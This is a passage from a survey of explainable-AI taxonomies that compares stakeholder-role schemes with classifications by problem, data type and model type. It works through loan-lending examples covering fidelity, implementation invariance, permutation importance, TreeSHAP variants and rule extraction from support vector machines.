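| Operator | Staff who deal with the applicant | Explanations, and inner workings if needed to ask good questions |
| Executor | Senior staff who decide how to act on the system's output | Explanations |
| Decision-subject | The applicant | Explanations, and sometimes inner workings |
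| Data-subject | Earlier applicants whose records trained the model | Inner workings and training data |
| Examiner | A regulator or ombudsman | Explanations and inner workings |

Ras and colleagues had put the applicant and the earlier borrowers into one category, the data subject. Combining these roles makes little difference for a pedestrian in front of a self-driving car, since the car both records her and reacts to her. It matters a good deal for loans, because someone who repaid a loan years ago never sees an output of the new model. A local explanation is no use to her, but she may want to know what would happen if the lender deleted her data. Tomsett and colleagues point out that the answer depends on the model. A neural network stays the same until someone retrains it, whereas a nearest-neighbour model changes immediately because it classifies each case by looking up similar stored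 cases.

Examiners, such as auditors, also need any explanation they reconstruct after the event to be identical to the one the applicant received. Tomsett and colleagues don't apply this requirement to particular methods, but it would be hard to meet with LIME, which chooses its altered copies of the input at random. A lender using LIME would have to store each explanation, or at least the random choices and the version of the model used to produce it.

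People in different roles can also have conflicting interests. An applicant would like to know how to lower her risk score, but the lender may fear that she will use this information to game the system. Tomsett and colleagues suggest that a system's owner could give different roles different levels of access. For example, the owner could show explanations that cite similar cases only to people who have the right to see the personal data in those cases.

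The roles can still be hard to assign. In a scenario about a system that advises doctors, Tomsett and colleagues could not decide whether the executor was the doctor, who acts on the system's advice and is accountable for it, or the patient, who ultimately decides on the treatment.

### Separating what people know from what they need

Other role schemes are coarser. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, found three roles in interpretability work: model builders, model breakers (domain experts, product managers and auditors) and model consumers. Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, object that "consumer" could describe both a doctor and her patient, who need quite different explanations of the same diagnosis.

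Suresh and colleagues think the underlying mistake in these schemes is to infer people's needs from their roles or expertise. The schemes give debugging tools to the people who built the model, assuming that builders have both the knowledge and the need. But an auditor with much less technical knowledge may also want to examine individual cases. Patients and other people affected by the model may notice errors that developers never see, because the errors don't affect developers.

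Their alternative describes knowledge and needs separately. Knowledge can be formal (theory), instrumental (skill with tools) or personal (lived experience), and each kind can concern machine learning, the field the data comes from, or the social setting. This gives nine combinations, and one person can be an expert in some and a novice in others. A doctor may have formal knowledge of medicine but none of machine learning. A mortgage applicant may know well how lenders have treated her neighbourhood without knowing statistics or banking.

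Needs come in three levels. The top level has two long-term goals, understanding the model and trusting it. The middle level has seven objectives, such as improving the model, justifying a decision to someone else, or contesting one. The bottom level has five tasks, such as judging whether a prediction is reliable or detecting discriminatory behaviour. The same task can serve several objectives. For example, detecting discrimination helps a person contest a decision and helps a bank decide how far to rely on the model.

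Suresh and colleagues used the scheme to code 58 papers, with at least two of them coding each paper. Instrumental knowledge of machine learning appeared in 23 papers, and formal knowledge of the social setting, such as an ethicist's, appeared in four. The objectives of improving a model and justifying a decision each appeared in 21 papers, contesting a decision in seven, and understanding how one's own data is used in six. The papers on these last two objectives mostly made legal arguments that people have such needs, without building methods to meet them. The sample left out papers that introduced a new technique without discussing its users, so the rarer categories were probably even more neglected across the whole field.

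Suresh and colleagues left out persuading users, which is a goal of explanations in some papers, because it is the company's need rather than the user's. That seems right for a scheme of users' needs, but it means the scheme can't be used to describe the persuasive explanations that worried Herman.

### From needs to properties of methods

In *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021) return to a short list of roles: users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators. A deployer is someone who decides where to use a system, such as a hospital manager who buys diagnostic software. They extracted 29 needs, such as debugging and informed consent, from more than 100 publications and assigned each to the groups most likely to have it. The evidence for these assignments is weak. Where the publications named no group, Langer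 and colleagues made their own assignments, which they call "mostly common-sense". Most of the publications also claimed that explanations would help but did not test this.

In one account, an explanation method produces information, the information improves someone's understanding, and better understanding may then satisfy that person's need. The situation can affect more than one of these steps. A person under time pressure may learn less from the same information, and someone may need a deeper understanding when more is at stake. If an explanation fails to help, researchers can check each step to find out why.

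Langer and colleagues also distinguish two ways of satisfying a need. A loan applicant may want to know whether a lending system is fair, or she may want it to be fair. An explanation can directly help her learn whether the system is fair, but it helps make the system fair only if someone acts on what it reveals. The two sometimes conflict, because a person who understands a system's weaknesses may trust it less. They cite an earlier experiment on automated personnel selection in which additional information made the system seem more transparent but lowered people's acceptance of it.

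They do connect some needs to the standard properties of methods. Affected parties who care about fairness will probably focus on their own treatment, which calls for local explanations. Regulators may focus on fairness across the population, which calls for global explanations. These tend to be more complex and require more background knowledge. The two groups therefore need different methods even though both want fairness. The table by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues hides this difference by listing "fairness" next to both groups.

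### Sorting by question

Another option is to classify methods by the question a person asks. *How to choose an Explainability Method?* (2021) describes an approach that treats an explanation as the answer to one or more of a stakeholder's questions and supplies a list of questions to choose from. The decision tree of Arya and colleagues works similarly. Questions have a practical advantage over roles, because "what would have had to be different?" leads directly to counterfactual explanations, whoever asks it.

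People also ask questions that no such method can answer. *Information That Matters* (2024) analyses questions from people affected by algorithmic decisions. The questions covered the practical side of a system's design, the reasons for its features, and context and values. One participant asked what good it did to record whether a patient had been at the refrigerator at three o'clock. A feature attribution could show how much the refrigerator visit contributed to an output, but not why anyone had decided to monitor it.

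### Whether the type of user makes a difference

All these schemes assume that different people respond differently to the same explanation. Some evidence supports this, though the differences are not always the expected ones.

Ehsan and colleagues compared people with and without a background in AI. Participants watched three robots cross a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food for stranded explorers. The robots took the same steps and differed only in how they explained them. One gave reasons in plain language, another stated its actions without reasons, and the third displayed the numerical values it had learned for the actions available in each situation, which determined its choices. Participants then rated and ranked the robots on qualities such as intelligence and understandability, and explained their choices in writing.

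Both groups trusted the numbers too much, though for different reasons, and the people with an AI background were more inclined to do so. Both groups also used the explanations in ways the researchers had not intended. These findings cast doubt on any scheme that runs from novice to expert and assumes that experts can safely handle raw detail. However, the experiment measured impressions, and Buçinca and colleagues had found that the explanations people like best can leave them more exposed to an AI's mistakes. The robots used a table of learned values rather than a deep network, so the result concerns how people react to explanations, not how well any method explains deep learning.

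Ehsan and colleagues cite fieldwork in which business analysts saw an accuracy score as an overall grade, while data scientists looking at the same score thought about the types of error behind it. A case study in *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020) also found that people familiar with the technical side of computing differed markedly from others in how confident and understandable they found explanations.

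### Whether a user category can select a method

Knowing the type of user may not be enough to choose an explanation method. Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not prescribe when to use local explanations or heatmaps, and they give an example that shows why no list of users could. A mortgage applicant lives in a neighbourhood that lenders have long discriminated against. If she wants to be approved next time, it helps her to know that an extra $3,000 of income would have been enough. If she wants to contest the refusal, the same counterfactual does her a disservice because it puts the burden on her to change. Evidence that the model treats applicants like her arbitrarily or unfairly would be much more useful. The explanation she needs depends on her objective, even though her role and knowledge are the same in both cases.

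Researchers choosing a method have tended to add a second taxonomy. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) uses the five groups of Langer and colleagues to describe who needs explanations, then selects methods for a clinical system with Speith's taxonomy, which sorts by properties such as local or global. *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) presents one explanation, a flowchart of a whole decision process, with text, through conversation and interactively. In Speith's terms, the basic explanation is the same each time. Researchers may therefore do much of the work of adapting an explanation to its audience after choosing the method, when they decide how to present the result.

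Some user groups need things that explanation methods do not produce. P7001, a transparency standard from the engineering association IEEE, names five groups, including safety certifiers, accident investigators and expert witnesses. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) reports that certifiers need to know what steps the developers took to verify and validate the system, which depends on record-keeping. It also cites interviews in which stakeholders saw a benefit in access to the development team.

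The best defence of user categories is that they can rule methods out. Langer and colleagues believe some methods suit some groups better than others, but leave to future research how far knowing the stakeholders narrows the choice. The loan scenario already supports a few exclusions. Local explanations of outputs can't help an earlier borrower who never receives an output. An auditor can't rely on a method that gives a different answer each time, unless the lender has kept the original. An applicant should not receive an explanation built from other customers' files. These exclusions are sound because they follow from what each person can see or is entitled to see.

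Taxonomies are much less reliable when they rule out explanations for a type of user based on assumptions about what that user can understand or would want. *Learning Classifier Systems for Self-Explaining Socio-Technical-Systems* (2022) reports a study of stakeholders at two factories. Production managers mainly wanted to know how well the system performed, and operators wanted to check its decisions against their own judgement. The categories fit these two roles, although needs also varied between individuals, and some groups differed between the two plants. The company's director of smart factory had expected only data scientists to want to analyse the full model, but the process engineers wanted to as well, and they needed the most detailed and varied explanations of all the stakeholders.

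## Guidotti's classification by type of problem

Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, classified methods by the problem they solve rather than by who needs the explanation. They agreed that a user's expertise and available time matter. But only a few of the papers they reviewed considered expertise, and none tested how long people take to understand an explanation, so they had little basis for classifying methods by user. They recorded four features of each method: the problem, the form of the explanation (which they call the "explanator"), the type of black box and the type of data. A reader who knows all four can find suitable methods among the 54 in their main table.

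### Four problems

In these definitions, a black box is a function $b$ that takes a record $x$ and returns a label, such as "repay" or "default". $D$ is a dataset of records with their true labels, and $f$ now stands for the explanation method, not the model.

To explain the model, a method has to return an understandable global surrogate $c_g$:

$$f(b,D)=c_g,\qquad \varepsilon_g(c_g)=E$$

The second function, $\varepsilon_g$, turns the surrogate into a set of explanations $E$, for instance by reading the rules off a decision tree. Trepan, which Craven and Shavlik introduced in 1996, trains such a tree to imitate a neural network. An ordinary tree runs short of data as it grows, because every test divides the records into smaller groups. Trepan can use the network to label as many new records as it needs, so it has plenty of data for choosing even the lowest tests.

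To explain an outcome, a method returns a local surrogate $c_l$, from which $\varepsilon_l$ derives an explanation $e$ of one record:

$$f(b,D)=c_l,\qquad \varepsilon_l(b,c_l,x)=e$$

LIME is the obvious example, although the definition doesn't quite fit it. LIME builds a new surrogate for each record, so $f$ would also need $x$ as an input, which is easy to add.

Inspection of the black box requires no surrogate. The method returns a visual or textual representation $v$ of how the black box behaves:

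$$f(b,D)=v$$

A partial dependence plot, for example, could show how a bank's average prediction changes as income rises.

The last problem is the design of a transparent box, meaning a model that is explainable by design. A learning procedure $\mathcal{L}_c$ produces it directly from the data:

$$\mathcal{L}_c(D)=c$$

One such model is the falling rule list, a series of if–then rules in order of how probable they make some outcome.

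Guidotti and colleagues set aside two complications because they found too little work on them. An outsider may have only a fixed set of past decisions and no way to query the black box, and the black box may use features that the outsider doesn't know about. Both complications seem likely when a regulator examines a bank.

### Fidelity and accuracy

Fidelity compares a surrogate's outputs with those of the black box, while accuracy compares them with the true labels $y_i$. For $n$ records,

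$$\text{fidelity}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[c(x_i)=b(x_i)],\qquad \text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[c(x_i)=y_i]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the two labels match and 0 if they don't.

Suppose a black box predicts whether 1,000 borrowers will repay, and a decision tree makes the same prediction for 930 of them. The tree's fidelity is 0.93. Its accuracy depends on which model is right about the other 70. If the black box is right about 900 borrowers, and the tree is right in 20 of the 70 disagreements, then the tree is right about 900 − 50 + 20 = 870 borrowers, and its accuracy is 0.87. The tree's accuracy could be anywhere from 0.83 to 0.97, depending on how the 70 cases split. A tree with an accuracy of 0.97 would be a better model than the black box, but as an explanation it would fail to show 70 of the black box's 100 mistakes.

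A surrogate can also achieve high fidelity by always predicting the most common outcome. If the black box predicts default for only 100 of the 1,000 borrowers, a surrogate that predicts repayment for everyone has a fidelity of 0.90 but explains none of the predicted defaults. Guidotti and colleagues also allow measuring fidelity with the F1-score, which combines precision and recall. That surrogate's F1-score for predictions of default would be zero.

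### Explanators, black boxes and data

Guidotti and colleagues distinguish eight explanators:

- decision trees
- decision rules
- feature importance
- saliency masks, which highlight the parts of an image or text that most affected the output
- sensitivity analysis, which measures how the output responds to changes in the input
- partial dependence plots
- prototypes, which are typical examples
- neuron activation, which shows the units that respond to particular inputs

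The black boxes are neural networks, deep networks, tree ensembles and support vector machines, with a separate category for model-agnostic methods. The data are tables, images, text or any type.

Their table shows that researchers had covered these combinations unevenly by 2018. Of the 22 methods that explain a whole model, eight were for neural networks, but none was specifically for deep ones. Of the ten methods for deep networks, five explain single outcomes and five inspect the network. A likely reason is that a surrogate is only as readable as its features. A loan officer can follow a decision tree that tests income and debts, but a tree that tests the brightness of individual pixels would be very hard for anyone to understand.

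Another column marks the methods that only query the black box. Trepan is one of them, so it is model-agnostic in practice, although the table lists it under neural networks.

### Two networks with the same outputs

Two deep networks that give the same output for every input are the same function $b$, so a method that takes only $b$ and $D$ must give both the same explanation, even if they work differently inside.

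Such pairs are easy to construct. Replacing one hidden unit in any network with two copies, each with half the original's outgoing weights, changes a description of the network's units but none of its outputs. Guidotti and colleagues mention a discovery by Radford and colleagues (2017) that a single unit in a deep network for text could judge sentiment about as well as strong existing systems. Replacing that unit in the same way would produce two such units. The survey lists this discovery under inspection, but a representation that depends only on $b$ and $D$ could not include it.

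Shallow models can cause the same difficulty. Chipman and colleagues (1998) summarised a random forest by grouping similar trees and presenting a typical tree from each group, but two forests can compute the same function with different trees. However, they used the trees to build a surrogate, which a researcher can still check against the forest's outputs, whereas Radford's finding was the internal unit itself.

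Some of the listed explanators fit the definitions only in part. Under neuron activation, Guidotti and colleagues include a 2015 tool by Yosinski and colleagues that displays the activity of each layer and also searches for images that strongly excite a chosen unit. The second technique is known as activation maximization:

$$x^*=\arg\max_x\ a_k(x)-R(x)$$

Here $a_k$ is the activation of unit $k$, and $R$ penalises images that look unnatural. The method fits if unit $k$ is the output for "zebra", because the result then depends only on how the network's output varies with its input, but the method does not fit if $k$ is a hidden unit.

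Saliency masks also differ in whether they depend on a network's internals. Grad-CAM builds its mask from the activations of a late layer, so two networks with the same outputs can get different masks. Fong and Vedaldi (2017) alter the image and measure how the output changes, so their mask depends only on inputs and outputs. Neither kind of mask can make predictions, so neither is the local surrogate that the definition of outcome explanation requires, and the fidelity formula can't be applied to either.

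The oddest placement is Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), who reconstruct images from a deep network's internal representation of them. Guidotti and colleagues list this method under transparent design, as a kind of prototype, although it starts from an already trained network. They admit that it has more to do with image reconstruction than with explaining black boxes. Their scheme had no category for methods that explain a representation, while the one Gilpin and colleagues published the same year did.

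### Implementation invariance

Sundararajan and colleagues had already turned this limit into a requirement for feature attribution. They call two networks functionally equivalent if their outputs are equal for all inputs, and an attribution method satisfies implementation invariance if it always gives such networks identical scores. They illustrate it with two small networks, in which $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ equals $z$ when $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise:

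$$g_1=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr)$$

$$g_2=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr)$$

The expressions inside the outer brackets differ only when $x_1$ is below 1, where both networks output 0. Both networks output 1 at the input $(3,1)$ and 0 at the baseline $(0,0)$.

Integrated gradients gives both networks the same scores. On the straight line from the baseline to the input, each network's output stays at 0 for the first half and then rises, with a gradient of 1 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$. The scores are therefore 3 × ½ = 1.5 for $x_1$ and 1 × (−½) = −0.5 for $x_2$.

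DeepLIFT, a method that passes differences from the baseline back through the layers, gives different scores. In $g_1$, the value that enters the final unit rises by 2, from −1 to 1, while the output rises by only 1. DeepLIFT therefore halves the contributions of 3 and −1 to 1.5 and −0.5. In $g_2$, the same value rises from 0 to 1, so nothing is halved. The first unit's output rises by 2 and the second's by 1, and the scores are 2 and −1. Both pairs of scores add up to 1, so the completeness check wouldn't reveal the discrepancy.

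This is because gradients obey the chain rule, so the intermediate steps cancel out, whereas differences across a whole step generally don't obey it. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which also passes scores back layer by layer, fails the requirement too. Plain gradients and LIME satisfy it. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn note that SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, also satisfy it.

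Integrated gradients is model-specific but satisfies the requirement, because its scores don't depend on how the network is built. The survey's column for methods that only query the black box records the access a method needs, so it doesn't identify the methods whose explanations depend only on the input–output function. The definitions also need a small adjustment to cover integrated gradients. A label jumps between values and has no useful gradient, so $b$ has to return the network's score.

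Sundararajan and colleagues argue that attributions shouldn't depend on which of two equivalent sets of parameters training settles on, since the difference can be due to something as trivial as the starting values. This argument is convincing if someone wants to know how much each input mattered to the output. But it sets the wrong requirement for explaining how the network computes its answer, because it would rule out every true description of the internals.

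One of their own applications involved both kinds of question. In a network that predicts whether molecules are active against a given target, integrated gradients gave several atoms identical scores even though they were bonded to different atoms. The scores suggested a fault, but integrated gradients ignores a network's implementation, so the researchers had to examine the architecture to find the cause. They found that the network didn't fully combine the features of atoms with those of atom pairs.

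### Sorting by data type instead

Integrated gradients also shows that the four problems don't separate methods cleanly. Guidotti and colleagues put it under inspection, as a form of sensitivity analysis, and LIME under outcome explanation, although both are local feature attribution methods.

*Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021; journal version 2023) revises the survey and shares three of its authors. Explanation methods had multiplied, and the team thought that researchers still lacked an up-to-date classification by the type of explanation returned, with a comparison of the results. They concentrated on methods from 2018 onwards with usable code, so that they could run them. The new scheme divides methods first by data type and then by form of explanation.

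| Data | Forms of explanation |
|---|---|
| Tables | Rules, feature importance |
| Images | Saliency maps, concept attribution (such as how much stripes affect the output "zebra") |
| Text | Highlighted words, attention scores (how the words in a sentence relate to each other) |
| All three | Prototypes, counterfactuals |

This groups integrated gradients and LIME together as saliency maps for images. It also gives counterfactuals a category. One method recommends changes that would turn a random forest's negative prediction into a positive one. In 2018, Guidotti and colleagues had listed it under explaining the whole model, although it gives advice about individual cases.

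Grouping methods by what they return also made them easier to compare. Bodria and colleagues tested LIME and SHAP on two tabular datasets, using two tree ensembles for each. In all four cases, LIME had higher fidelity, but SHAP did better on a variant of the deletion test, which measures the correlation between features' scores and the effect of removing them. For one ensemble that predicted people's incomes, LIME had a fidelity of 0.98 and a correlation of 0.03, while SHAP had a fidelity of 0.88 and a correlation of 0.36.

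The two results are compatible. A surrogate can reproduce a model's outputs while attributing them to the wrong features, especially when features vary together. But neither result is strong evidence for one method over the other. The team used only 50 test records, and the correlations varied widely between records. SHAP doesn't train a surrogate, so the team had to train a classifier on its scores to calculate its fidelity.

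The revision by Bodria and colleagues has its own inconsistencies. It labels LRP model-agnostic in its table of methods for tabular data but model-specific in its table for images. The second label is correct, because LRP works through a network's layers.

The reorganisation was partly a step back for deep networks. The list of explanation types no longer includes neuron activation. Concept attribution and attention scores do draw on a network's internals, but the new scheme sorts them by whether the data are images or text. Data type partly indicates model type. In the 2018 table, all seven methods that target a named type of black box and work only on images or only on text are for deep networks. But the new scheme puts a deep network trained on bank records in the same group as a random forest, and it has no category for explanations of the network's hidden units.

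## Arrieta's classification by shallow and deep models

Unlike Bodria and colleagues, who sort by data type, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues sort post-hoc methods by the kind of model each one explains, so methods for random forests are separate from those for deep networks. Their survey went online in 2019 and appeared in the journal *Information Fusion* in 2020. It covers about 400 works and has more than 5,000 citations.

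The survey contains a general taxonomy and a separate one for deep networks, which extends the categories of Gilpin and colleagues. The general taxonomy is a tree:

- Models that are explainable by design: linear and logistic regression, decision trees, nearest-neighbour models, rule-based learners, Bayesian models, and generalized additive models (which add up a separate curve for each feature)
- Post-hoc methods
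  - for any model
  - for shallow models: tree ensembles and support vector machines
  - for deep networks: multilayer networks (plain stacks of layers), convolutional networks (which scan images with small filters) and recurrent networks (which read a sequence step by step)

Depth only partly determines whether a model is classed as shallow or deep. A network with a single hidden layer belongs to the deep branch because it consists of neural units, but a perceptron, which has only one unit, counts as explainable by design.

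### How a decision tree loses its transparency

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues call a model "transparent" if it is explainable by design, and they distinguish three levels of transparency. The names of the levels come from *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016).

- A model is **simulatable** if a person can think through all of it at once.
- It is **decomposable** if a person can understand each input, parameter and calculation without extra tools.
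- It is **algorithmically transparent** if a person can understand the process that leads from input to output, and can explore the model fully by mathematical analysis.

The levels are nested, so a simulatable model is also decomposable, and a decomposable one is also algorithmically transparent.

A single decision tree can pass through all three levels of transparency. If a bank's tree applies at most three tests to each applicant, it has at most seven tests and eight outcomes in total. A loan officer could keep the whole tree in her head, so it is simulatable. If the tree grows to ten tests per applicant, it can have 1,023 tests and 1,024 outcomes. She can still understand each test and follow one applicant through the tree, but she can't reason about the tree as a whole, so it is only decomposable. If the bank then replaces income and debts with complicated formulas that combine dozens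 of entries, she can no longer understand the individual tests either, and the tree is only algorithmically transparent.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues don't say how large a model can be before a person can no longer simulate it, so researchers have to set their own limits. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which still uses the three levels of transparency, caps the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

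Algorithmic transparency is the hardest level to apply. In 2016 the term referred to the training algorithm. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define it by the process that produces an output, but their example, that people can understand a linear model's error surface, concerns training. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) counts nearest-neighbour models as algorithmically transparent because they follow a clear procedure of finding the most similar stored case and copying its class. A random forest's procedure is just as clear, since it runs every tree and counts the votes. Yet Barredo Arrieta and colleagues hold that combining trees removes every level of transparency. Their definition doesn't explain why fifty small trees together are not algorithmically transparent if one enormous tree is.

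Arrieta et al.'s classification affects which models get an explanation. They state in their summary that decision trees need no post-hoc analysis, even at the lowest level of transparency. But an applicant assessed by a tree with thousands of unreadable tests needs an explanation as much as one assessed by a random forest.

### Six kinds of post-hoc explanation

The survey distinguishes six kinds of explanation for models that are not transparent. The last column of this table uses distinctions that Speith later drew.

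| Kind | What it involves | What the category describes |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Sentences or symbols that describe how the model works | Output format |
| Visual | A picture of the model's behaviour | Output format |
| Local | An explanation of one part of the model's behaviour | Scope |
| By example | Representative cases from the data | Result |
| Simplification | A new, simpler model that imitates the original | Technique |
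| Feature relevance | A score for each feature | Result |

One method can belong to several categories. The survey's diagram lists LIME under both simplification and local explanation, each time as a "rule-based learner", although LIME fits a linear model. It lists SHAP under feature relevance, local explanation and visual explanation.

Some placements are harder to defend, such as the survey's listing of influence functions, which trace a prediction back to the training data, under feature relevance methods for any model. Their natural output is a set of influential training examples, and they require the model's gradients, which a random forest doesn't have.

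Speith warns that drawing such categories side by side suggests they are mutually exclusive and equally important. He still thinks this kind of taxonomy suits newcomers best because it covers so many methods. His own scheme has separate dimensions for technique, result, output format and scope, so LIME's labels no longer conflict.

### Permutation importance and surrogate trees

A tree ensemble combines the outputs of many decision trees. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) writes it as a weighted sum,

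$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}w_i\,f_i(x)$$

where $f_i$ is a single tree and $w_i$ its weight. In a random forest the weights are equal. In a boosted ensemble, each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues found that most explanations of ensembles used feature relevance or simplification.

The classic feature-relevance method is permutation importance, which Breiman introduced for random forests in 2001. Suppose a forest predicts correctly whether 900 of 1,000 borrowers will repay, an accuracy of 0.90. A researcher shuffles the income column, so that each borrower gets someone else's income and everything else stays the same. If accuracy falls to 0.78, the importance of income is

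$$I_{\text{income}}=0.90-0.78=0.12$$

If shuffling the borrowers' ages lowers accuracy only to 0.89, age has an importance of 0.01.

The score is global, so it can't explain why the bank refused a particular applicant. It also doesn't show whether a higher income helps or hurts. Related features can make each other look unimportant. If the records contain both salary and income tax, the forest can recover much of what it loses from one by using the other. Shuffling also creates implausible borrowers, such as someone with a tiny salary and an enormous tax bill.

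Breiman calculated permutation importance by testing each tree on the records left out of its training sample, which random forests make convenient. With a separate test set, the same calculation works on any model that makes predictions. The survey still puts the method in the branch for ensembles, which reflects its origin more than its range of uses.

Simplification replaces the forest with a smaller model. One approach draws random records, labels them with the forest, and trains a single tree on the results, much as Trepan does with a neural network. Another picks the forest's most representative tree, the one with the smallest average distance from all the others.

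In *Interpreting Random Forests*, Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) compared 12 ways of summarising a forest on 11 simulated problems and 67 benchmark datasets. They measured separately how closely each summary matched the forest's predictions and its use of variables. No method was best at everything, and the two measures could conflict. In a simulation where two subgroups depended on different variables, the most representative tree matched the forest's use of variables best and its predictions worst. In simulations with linear effects, a linear surrogate reproduced the predictions well but used the variables quite differently from the forest.

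Guidotti and colleagues' fidelity formula measures only how closely a surrogate's predictions match the forest's, so it would give the linear surrogate a higher score. The formula is suitable for someone who wants a compact substitute for the forest, but it is the wrong test for an auditor who wants to know what the forest relied on.

To keep summaries simple, Mairhöfer and colleagues required every final branch to hold at least 10% of the training records for most of the tree-based methods, which allows at most ten outcomes and nine tests. This limit did not apply to the most representative tree because it is taken unchanged from the forest, whose trees can be deep.

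### TreeSHAP and later work on ensembles

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues reported in 2019 that research on ensembles had concentrated on random forests and similar models, with little work on boosting. That has changed, largely because of TreeSHAP, a fast version of SHAP that Lundberg and colleagues developed for tree ensembles. According to *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026), TreeSHAP and related methods also made local explanation of ensembles much more popular.

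SHAP scores are Shapley values, which require the model's expected output for every subset of known features. With 30 features, there are more than a billion subsets. TreeSHAP avoids listing them by tracking all the subsets through each tree at once. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives TreeSHAP's running time as $O(TLD^2)$ for $T$ trees with $L$ leaves and depth $D$. For 500 trees with 32 leaves and a depth of 5, that is on the order of 400,000 steps.

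TreeSHAP has two variants that treat unknown features differently. The path-dependent variant follows both branches of a test on an unknown feature and weights them by how many training records went each way. The interventional variant fills in values from a reference dataset. The two variants give different scores when features are correlated.

Suppose a decision tree approves applicants (output 1) only if they have both a high income and savings. Of 100 training applicants, 45 have both, 45 have neither, five have only a high income and five have only savings. The tree tests income first, and the applicant in question has both a high income and savings.

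| Known features | Expected output, path-dependent | Expected output, interventional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Income | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Savings | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the path-dependent variant, learning the applicant's income raises the expected output by 0.45 if income comes first and by 0.50 if it comes second. Income's score is the average of the two, 0.475, and the same calculation gives savings a score of 0.075. The interventional variant gives each feature 0.275. Both pairs add up to 0.55, the difference between the model's output for this applicant and its average output.

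The bank could instead test savings first and approve the same people. The interventional scores would stay the same, but the path-dependent scores would swap. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) notes that the path-dependent variant can explain equivalent trees differently, and that it is the most widely used variant because it is fast. The path-dependent variant therefore lacks the implementation invariance that Sundararajan and colleagues required for deep networks. An applicant has good reason to object to scores that depend on the order of the bank's tests, since that order doesn't affect her result.

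Work on ensembles has continued. *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm* (2025) presents a method for splitting an ensemble's function into separate components. The method requires access to the trees, which proprietary software doesn't always allow. *qshap* (2026) is a package for boosted trees that divides $R^2$, the share of variation in the outcome that a model accounts for, among the features. It serves a similar purpose to permutation importance but uses Shapley values.

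Researchers also train tree ensembles to imitate other black boxes and then apply TreeSHAP to the imitation, as *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* describes. This method is hard to place among the six kinds. The imitation is a surrogate, but nobody can read it directly, so the only "simplification" is that the scores are easier to compute.

### Rules from support vector machines

A support vector machine separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin on either side. Its decision depends only on the support vectors, the training points closest to the boundary:

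$$f(x)=\operatorname{sign}\Bigl(\sum_{i}\alpha_i\,y_i\,K(x_i,x)+b\Bigr)$$

Here $x_i$ is a support vector, $y_i$ its class (+1 or −1), $\alpha_i$ its weight and $b$ a constant. The kernel $K$ measures similarity and allows the boundary to curve. A loan officer could examine every support vector and still not know what kind of applicant the model accepts.

Many researchers have tried to turn this sum into rules. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues sort their methods by how much information they use: the support vectors alone, the support vectors and the boundary, or the support vectors together with the training data. Núñez, Angulo and Català (2002), in *Rule extraction from support vector machines*, took the last approach:

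1. Train the support vector machine.
2. Use a clustering algorithm to find a prototype, or typical point, for each class.
3. Draw an ellipsoid or a box around the prototype, using the farthest support vector in its group to set the size.
4. Check for overlap with other classes, for instance whether the region contains another class's support vector. If it does, divide the data into more groups and repeat.
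5. Turn each finished region into a rule.

One test of this approach used a well-known dataset of iris flowers. One rule classified a flower as *Iris versicolor* if its sepals were 4.42 to 7.13 cm long and 2.04 to 3.50 cm wide, and its petals 2.89 to 5.17 cm long and 0.90 to 1.79 cm wide. Over 30 random splits of the data, the average error was 3% for the support vector machine and 4.7% for box-shaped rules.

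These are error rates against the true species, so they put bounds on fidelity but don't measure it directly. The rules and the machine must agree wherever both are right, so they agreed on between 92.3% and 98.3% of the test flowers on average. But Núñez and colleagues used only four features, and a box with limits on 40 would be much harder to read, even if it fitted as well.

Other researchers used pictures. In drug discovery, one team coloured a molecule's atoms according to the weights of a linear support vector machine, so that chemists could see which parts to modify.

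Barredo Arrieta and colleagues note that none of the work they reviewed on support vector machines was dated after 2017. They suggest that researchers had moved to deep learning, or that people already understood these models so well that there was little left to improve. *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (2025) lists a later example, a 2022 paper by Barbado, Corcho and Benjamins on extracting rules from support vector machines that detect anomalies. Barbado and Benjamins also co-wrote the 2019 survey.

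*Logic-based Explanations for Linear Support Vector Classifiers with Reject Option* (2024) explains a model's output by finding a set of feature values that guarantees it, whatever the other features are. Suppose a model accepts an applicant when the score $4x_1+x_2+x_3-2.5$ is positive, and every feature lies between 0 and 1. If $x_1=1$, the score is at least 1.5, so $x_1=1$ is a complete explanation of the acceptance. LIME offers no such guarantee. The method also handles models that can give no answer when the score is too close to the boundary. It is clearly local, but it gives no relevance scores and builds no simpler model, so the other five kinds fit it poorly.

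### The dispute over accuracy and transparency

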